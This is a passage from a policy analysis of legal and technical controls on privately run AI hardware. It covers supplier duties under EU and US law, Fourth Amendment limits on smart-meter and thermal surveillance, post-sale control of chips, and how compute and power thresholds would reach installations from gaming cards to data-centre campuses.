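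Proposals that do cover data centres are mostly about resource use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require AI data centres above 50 MW to report their environmental footprint every year. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) proposed that data-centre developers and operators disclose their energy and water needs. Neither proposal is meant to reveal which models a data centre runs.

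### Duties in European law

The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop, import, distribute or professionally use AI systems. A bare server is not an AI system, so Dell would have no duties under the act merely for selling one. If Dell sold the server with a high-risk AI system already installed, such as software for ranking job applicants, it could count as a distributor and have to check the system's safety marking and documents. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company using that system would also have duties, including keeping its logs for at least six months. The act therefore regulates some privately run AI through its owners, but does not require suppliers to supervise it.

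Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, requires colocation providers to manage risks to their own services and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. It does not require them to examine a tenant's models. Electricity companies have similar duties to protect their own networks.

### Sensing activity inside a building

Any of these governments could require more of suppliers, but in the United States the Fourth Amendment would restrict how officials gathered information. It bars unreasonable government searches, and officials normally need a judge's warrant to search a home.

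In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis at home in Oregon. From a car in the street, they used a thermal camera to look for heat from high-powered lamps. Part of the house was unusually hot, and the agents used this, along with tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant. The Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that the scan was a search. Under this ruling, officials generally need a warrant to learn details of a home with a device the public does not commonly use, if they could otherwise have learned those details only by entering.

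Officials would probably need a warrant to use a thermal camera to detect the heat from an AI server in someone's home. The same reasoning would apply to a sensor that picked up a chip's electrical activity through a wall. The argument for requiring a warrant rests partly on the public not using thermal cameras, and it is weaker now that anyone can buy one that plugs into a phone.

Businesses have less protection from official observation of their outdoor areas than from entry into their buildings. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. Officials still generally need a company's consent or a warrant to enter its private server room.

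### Records that suppliers hold

Officials often ask a supplier for its records instead of watching the customer. Courts traditionally gave customers little protection in these cases, because the customers had voluntarily shared the information with the company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Investigators had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's mobile phone, including 12,898 location points. The Supreme Court held, again by 5 to 4, that this was a search, because such a detailed record reveals so much of a person's life. It left the older rule in place for ordinary business records, such as cheques and bank statements.

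A receipt for an AI server resembles a bank record much more than a record of someone's movements over four months. So a law requiring sellers to report purchases would probably survive a challenge from buyers, as the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements did in 1974.

Suppliers have some legal protection against demands for their customer records. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a hotel must first have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, are exempt from this rule. Unless courts added AI hardware to those trades, inspectors would have to give server dealers and landlords the same chance to contest a demand.

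### Smart meters in Naperville and Sacramento

Detailed meter data reveals more about a customer than a receipt does. The city of Naperville, Illinois, which owns its electric utility, was sued by a residents' group after it installed meters that recorded homes' electricity consumption every 15 minutes. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search, because the readings could show when people were at home and what they were doing. But it found the search reasonable because the city was collecting the data to run an electricity grid, not to look for crimes. The judges warned that this conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or made the data easily available to the police.

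In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that collecting smart-meter readings every 15 minutes was a reasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The court said its conclusion could change if the readings were more frequent or easier for police and other officials outside the utility to obtain. A search for AI servers could involve both, because officials would want more frequent readings and would use them to investigate. The decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerned a city-owned utility. The Fourth Amendment does not apply when a private utility reads its own meters for billing, though it may apply if the government then demands the readings.

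The Sacramento Municipal Utility District shared such data with police, who for more than a decade asked it to search the records of its 650,000 customers for households that might be growing cannabis. Analysts looked for high monthly totals and suspicious hourly patterns, and the utility passed on more than 33,000 tips. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that helped bring the lawsuit, the monthly usage that attracted attention fell from 7,000 kWh in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023.

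In November 2025 a county judge ruled that the programme broke a California law on the privacy of electricity data. The law let the utility help with an ongoing investigation, but routine searches of whole postcodes without a report of a crime did not qualify. The judge rejected a separate claim under the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The ruling is therefore most helpful to customers in states with a similar statute.

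An eight-chip server running constantly would exceed even the 2014 level, so police in Sacramento could have received a tip about an owner who was doing nothing illegal. A request about one address, based on evidence of a particular attack, would be much easier to defend.

The outcome is harder to predict for business premises. The Naperville court stressed the special privacy of the home, so a company would have a weaker constitutional claim to keep its load profile private. But the profile can reveal production schedules or a new project, so the company might rely on trade-secret law or confidentiality rules in the utility's tariff.

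### Meter data in Europe

European law protects personal data whether a private company or a government holds it. Meter readings from an identifiable household are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so anyone who collects or shares them needs a legal basis and may use only the data their purpose requires. In 2009 the Dutch Senate blocked a plan for compulsory smart meters after privacy objections, and the government then made the meters voluntary. In 2020 France's data-protection regulator ordered the energy companies EDF and Engie to correct how they obtained customers' consent to collect detailed readings.

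A law could authorise utilities to give readings to an AI regulator without consent, but a demand for every household's data would be open to legal challenge. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR applied to a Latvian tax office's request for data on everyone advertising cars on a website, and that the office could collect only what it needed for its specific purpose. The GDPR generally does not cover readings from a company's server room, unless they reveal something about an identifiable person, such as a sole trader working at home.

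### What does a seller control after the sale?

A chip maker might try to avoid these limits by writing restrictions into its sales, but it could not use patent law to enforce them against later owners. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them. Other companies, including Impression Products, bought the empty cartridges, then refilled and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that selling a cartridge ended Lexmark's patent rights in it, whatever conditions Lexmark had attached. Lexmark could still sue customers who broke their contracts.

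Nvidia could make a chip's first buyer promise not to run certain models, but it could not sue a second-hand buyer for patent infringement for running them. It could require each buyer to impose the promise on the next, but if one owner failed to do so, the promise would not bind later owners.

Software gives a seller more lasting control, because the maker usually licenses it rather than selling it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people who had paid for a design program were only licensees, so a man who bought used copies couldn't lawfully resell them. Every owner of an Nvidia chip needs Nvidia's driver, so Nvidia can make each new owner accept its licence terms, which could include a ban on dangerous uses. But in a case about cheating software for the game *World of Warcraft*, the same court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if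 the conduct involves a right that copyright protects, such as copying. If an owner broke the ban without doing so, Nvidia might have only an ordinary contract claim.

Disabling a chip after its sale is riskier for the maker. US computer-crime law forbids deliberately damaging a computer without authorisation, so a maker would want the owner's clear consent in advance. Sony faced a lawsuit after a 2010 update removed the PlayStation 3's ability to run Linux. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online games. Sony settled for $3.75 million.

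If the government ordered the shutdown, the owner might argue that this took private property and required compensation. Owners of bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, made a similar claim after a 2018 federal ban required them to destroy or surrender the devices without payment. Courts rejected their demands for compensation, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024 because it relied on a law against machine guns, and bump stocks did not fit that law's definition. An agency that tried to disable lawfully bought chips under a vaguely related statute could lose for the same reason.

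### When does a supplier count as the government?

Constitutional limits normally bind only the government, so it matters whether a supplier acts on its own or for officials. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private utility in Pennsylvania had cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that heavy regulation and a monopoly did not make the company's action an act of the state. Four years later, in *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft*, it held that a city-owned utility must tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them do so before it disconnects them.

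A private supplier can still come under constitutional limits if the government compels or strongly encourages its conduct. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to private railways in 1989 because federal rules governed how they tested their staff for drugs, though it upheld the tests. Congress has tried to avoid this problem by requiring online services to report images of child abuse that they find, without requiring them to search. A similar law could make a colocation provider report smuggled servers that its staff noticed during a delivery. If the law ordered staff to search tenants' cabinets for smuggled servers, a tenant could argue that the provider was conducting a government search.

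These limits would still apply if officials used informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may not coerce companies into cutting ties with a group in order to punish its views. A newspaper running AI on its own rack of servers could make the same argument if officials pressured its data-centre landlord.

When the government orders a cut-off, the owner is entitled to due process. Courts weigh the harm to the owner, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. An owner suspected of breaching paperwork rules should normally get notice and a hearing before the shutdown. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterward.

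The July FRONTIER Act has a procedure that Congress could adapt. An emergency order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the commerce secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Forty-five days would be too long for a clinic that depends on one server, so a version for small owners would need a hearing within days and someone who could restore service immediately after a mistake.

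### Agreements among rivals

Antitrust law would limit suppliers that tried to solve the problem privately. A company acting alone may generally choose its customers, although one as dominant as Nvidia has to avoid refusals that protect its monopoly. An agreement among rivals to refuse the same customers carries much more legal risk, even if they mean well. In the 1930s American dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that the wish to stop copying did not excuse the boycott. In 1978 it also rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

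Server sellers would be on safer legal ground if they shared facts about buyers but decided separately whom to serve. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information about builders who ordered more discounted cement than their projects needed, because each company was protecting itself from fraud. Server sellers could similarly warn one another about false addresses or straw purchasers. They would face more legal risk if they exchanged prices or agreed not to serve the buyers named in those warnings.

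A law requiring every seller to refuse certain buyers would largely remove the antitrust problem, since the sellers would be obeying an order rather than making an agreement. Alternatively, the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defence.

### Four duties compared

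The table sets out what US law would probably require for four duties that a government might place on suppliers.

| Duty | Authority needed | Most likely challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Record the sale of an AI server | A new federal statute for domestic sales; a state could cover sellers within its borders | Sellers demand review before inspectors see their records |
| Report a large electrical load | Existing powers of state regulators if the purpose is grid planning; a new statute if the purpose is AI safety | The agency has exceeded its powers, or has exposed business secrets |
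| Disclose detailed electricity use | A warrant for a suspect's home; a specific statute for wider collection | An unreasonable search, or a breach of state privacy law |
| Disable a device | A statute that defines the misuse and the procedure, or the owner's consent by contract | No fair hearing, or property taken without compensation |

The duties could also affect one another. A sales record might show that a house with unusual electricity use contains an eight-chip server, but owning the server is legal, so this alone would not justify a warrant. Investigators would still need evidence that somebody had used it to commit a crime.

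## Which sizes of installation would these controls reach?

A law imposing any of these duties would have to set a threshold, the minimum size of installation it covers. Existing and proposed thresholds differ enormously. Texas's grid-connection rules apply above 75 MW, while a draft AI treaty would apply to installations with more than 16 chips. Of four prominent thresholds, only the treaty's would cover a single new AI server, and none would cover one gaming computer running a downloaded model.

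### Four thresholds in common units

Governments and researchers have set these thresholds in different units, but an ordinary server links them. One Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, and a server with eight of them draws about 10 kW. The US remote-access rule applies above 12 million TPP:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips
- 758 ÷ 8 ≈ 95 servers
- 95 × 10 kW = 950 kW, or about 1 MW before cooling

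The EU's energy-reporting threshold is 500 kW. At 10 kW per server, that equals 50 servers, or 400 chips with a total of 6.3 million TPP.

| Threshold | TPP | H100 chips | Eight-chip servers | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: more than 16 H100s or equivalent | 253,440 | 16 | 2 | 20 kW |
| EU energy reporting: 500 kW | 6.3 million | 400 | 50 | 500 kW |
| US remote-access rule: more than 12 million TPP | 12 million | 758 | 95 | 950 kW |
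| Texas connection rules: more than 75 MW | 950 million | 60,000 | 7,500 | 75 MW |

The EU counts only the power demand of the computing equipment, but Texas counts the whole site's, so a data centre would reach the Texas threshold of 75 MW with somewhat fewer chips than the table gives.

Newer hardware changes these conversions. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has a TPP of about 2.9 million and draws around 125 kW. Four such racks draw 500 kW and provide 11.5 million TPP, nearly twice as much as 500 kW of H100s. A fixed power threshold therefore lets more computing go unreported as chips improve.

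### Why 16 chips?

The lowest threshold comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and track AI chips.

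The draft is on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two MIRI researchers. Article II of the draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s if the chips are in the same place, have fast enough links or work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building or one GB200 rack would count. Two of the H100 servers would not, because they are exactly at the limit. One server with eight of the newer B300 chips would count, because it has the computing power of 27 H100s measured by TPP, or 18 measured by 16-bit speed.

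Owners of covered chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, small owners might have to move their machines into a larger data centre and use them remotely. A private rack would then work something like a cloud service.

MIRI chose the 16-chip threshold mainly with training in mind. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. The threshold therefore doesn't show which finished models are safe to run on 16 chips.

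The limit of 16 H100s also reflects what inspectors could find. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, sites with 10,000 chips would probably be relatively easy to locate, it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 would be, and the search may become quite difficult below 100. The limit would affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. The treaty would let its governing body lower the limit, perhaps to eight.

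*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also attributes to the treaty a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of sixteen 80 GB chips, but Article II defines a covered cluster by computing power alone. The difference matters for inference because a 1,280 GB limit would be too small for Kimi K3 but leave room for many other strong models.

### Five installations compared

The next table gives rough capacities for hardware available by late 2026. It assumes 4-bit models and, for the two largest sites, that all the power goes to GB200 racks. One copy of a model can serve many users at once.

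| Installation | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Power | What it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card, 32 GB | 6,700 | 0.4 | Under 1 kW | A model with up to about 50 billion parameters |
| One eight-chip B300 server | 432,000 | 27 | About 14 kW | One copy of Kimi K3 |
| One 72-chip GB200 rack | 2.9 million | 182 | 125 kW | Up to eight copies of Kimi K3 |
| One-megawatt room, eight racks | 23 million | 1,450 | 1 MW | Up to 64 copies |
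| 100-megawatt campus, 800 racks | 2.3 billion | 145,000 | 100 MW | Up to 6,400 copies, or a very large training run |

At 40% of its top speed, the campus could perform 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, in about three weeks.

TPP is a poor measure of what a high-memory desktop can run. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 GB of memory, enough to hold GLM-5.3 at 4 bits per weight. The computer's TPP is only about 900, one-eighteenth of an H100's, so it would run the model slowly. But a register based on TPP would rank it far below a gaming card that can't hold the model at all.

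The controls would reach these installations very unevenly. Sale records and most landlord checks would need new laws, and the location reports would depend on Congress passing the Chip Security Act.

| Installation | Sale records | Location reports | Utility data | Landlord checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card or desktop | Not if the register covers only data-centre hardware | Excluded | Looks like household use | None |
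| Eight-chip server | Yes, if sellers record every server | If exported | Looks like a small business | Only in rented space |
| Full rack | Yes | If exported | Stands out in a house, less so in a factory | Likely, because few offices have liquid cooling |
| One-megawatt room | Yes, perhaps across several orders | If exported | Obvious on the meter; reportable in the EU | Likely, unless the owner has a suitable building |
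| 100-megawatt campus | Yes | If exported | Subject to special connection rules in Texas | Often none, because the operator may own the site |

Of these controls, only sales records could cover a domestic eight-chip server wherever its owner kept it. Several suppliers would probably notice an installation of a full rack or more, so a false sales record would be easier to catch. The remote-access rule would also bind the operator of a one-megawatt room outside the United States, but only if the operator supplied more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies or others the rule covers.

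### How does the reach change over time?

A fixed threshold protects less as models improve, even if the hardware stays the same. If the lags Epoch AI measured for open-weight models continue, a capability that first appears in a large data centre will reach private servers within months and gaming computers within about a year.

Costs are falling too. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A fixed budget therefore buys much more capability, but the number of chips needed hasn't necessarily fallen tenfold, because the price drop reflects better software and stronger competition as well as cheaper hardware.

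Small companies may buy their own hardware to save money. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested three Nvidia gaming cards and calculated that, for a company processing 30 million tokens a day, they would break even with commercial services within one to four months. That is about 350 tokens per second around the clock. Many small offices would use less and take longer to break even. The comparison also depends on a small model being good enough for the office's work.

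Owners can also get more from the same model by running it for longer, such as by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in one that is run for longer. The EU's AI Act and the revoked US reporting order set their thresholds by training alone, so neither would count this extra computation.

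To slow this erosion, the treaty bans research that would make AI more capable with less computing. *If Anyone Builds It* presents 16 chips as a plausible limit only in combination with that ban. A chip register in one country would not come with such a ban, so a threshold copied from the treaty would probably become outdated sooner.

### Inference spread across many machines

A group of owners could also combine machines that are each too small to meet any threshold. They could split one large model across several computers, or run a complete smaller model on each computer and divide the requests among them.

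A model can be split across computers in different places, with each computer holding some of the layers and passing its results to the next, but sending those results over the internet slows the model down. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. Their system, BloomBee, produced 108 tokens per second across 32 simultaneous requests, or about 3.4 tokens per second for each. That is too slow for many live conversations but adequate for processing a queue of documents.

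In a separate test, the researchers simulated slow home connections of 20 megabits per second and priced each GPU at $0.56 an hour. The best setup produced 41.8 tokens per second for each dollar of hourly cost, or about $6.65 per million tokens. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million output tokens for a much stronger model on its own servers. Pooling rented GPUs this way looks expensive, although owners with idle machines would mainly pay for electricity.

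Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, measured 2.8 to 2.9 tokens per second when three internet-connected computers generated text the usual way, one token at a time. Their design instead sends a whole passage through the network at once, and it reached 335 tokens per second with a 10-billion-parameter model. But they timed it with random weights, so the test didn't measure the quality of the text. The method also needs specially trained models, so it wouldn't speed up today's open-weight models.

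None of these tests used a model close in size to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest trained model that Chen and colleagues used had 65 billion. For now, splitting models over the internet does little to weaken controls on the hardware that runs the largest models.

Sharing out separate requests among computers avoids most of the delay, because each computer works alone. In *DICOMPUTE*, Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) argue that this could cost less than a central service at low volumes, especially on machines that would otherwise sit idle. In their example, which uses hypothetical prices, the distributed service is cheaper below 5.6 million requests a month. The researchers work for XDC Network, a blockchain company with an interest in the idea.

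A threshold can apply to machines collectively if they share a task or an owner. The treaty covers chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", so a pool of about 38 RTX 5090s would exceed its limit even if the cards were in different cities. Regulators could use an ownership register to add up the servers that belong to one company. But if 1,000 clinics each bought an eight-chip H100 server, the servers would total 127 million TPP, more than ten times the US threshold, with no single operator to regulate.

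### Chinese chips and consumer devices

The remote-access rule covers a controlled US chip even in a foreign-made server, and Morrison Foerster notes that it applies however small the server's share of US content is. US controls have less power over chips from other countries' suppliers, such as Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips could break US export rules because their makers had probably relied on US technology. That warning may deter multinational companies, but it doesn't require Huawei to report its sales to the US government.

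Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips and has a TPP of about 4.8 million, the equivalent of roughly 300 H100s. Outside estimates put its power use at about 560 kW. One system would exceed the EU's 500 kW threshold with less than half the computing power set in the US rule. Huawei's system needs more electricity for the same work, so it reaches power thresholds before TPP thresholds. The treaty lists the CloudMatrix 384 as an example of a covered cluster.

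Chinese sellers would have little commercial reason to adopt US-style duties voluntarily, since distrust of American tracking may win them customers. But China could require exporters of AI chips to obtain licences and provide information about the final user, as it has done for some rare-earth materials since April 2025. It would have more reason to share those records under a reciprocal agreement, which the treaty proposes.

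Consumer devices are harder to cover because there are so many. Manufacturers shipped roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards in 2024, many of them sold through ordinary shops. Retailers would resist identity checks that slowed sales, particularly if customers could avoid the checks by ordering from abroad. Apple and Nvidia could link devices to customer accounts more cheaply, but they would mainly collect information about people who edit videos or play games.

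### The cost of a lower threshold

Lowering the threshold from a rack to a server would bring in clinics, universities and small companies, but the number of servers would probably remain manageable, since a million AI chips fill only 125,000 eight-chip servers. Including gaming cards would add far more. If a tenth of the cards shipped in 2024 had enough memory to run a useful model, a register would gain 3.5 million entries a year, and spending ten minutes checking each buyer would take about 580,000 hours a year.

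A high threshold spares these users but also leaves out powerful systems. For example, two dozen or more copies of Kimi K3 would fit in an installation below 12 million TPP. A threshold of 75 MW, as in Texas, would leave out sites with tens of thousands of chips.

Regulators could reduce this trade-off by giving each duty its own threshold. Recording a sale takes little effort and reveals only who bought the server, so that duty could start at eight data-centre chips. Inspections and detailed reports on use are more intrusive and would be easier to justify for a rack or a one-megawatt room.

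Regulators could also lower the thresholds as models improve. But if a gaming card can run last year's best models, a threshold low enough to cover all hardware capable of running them would soon cover millions of homes.
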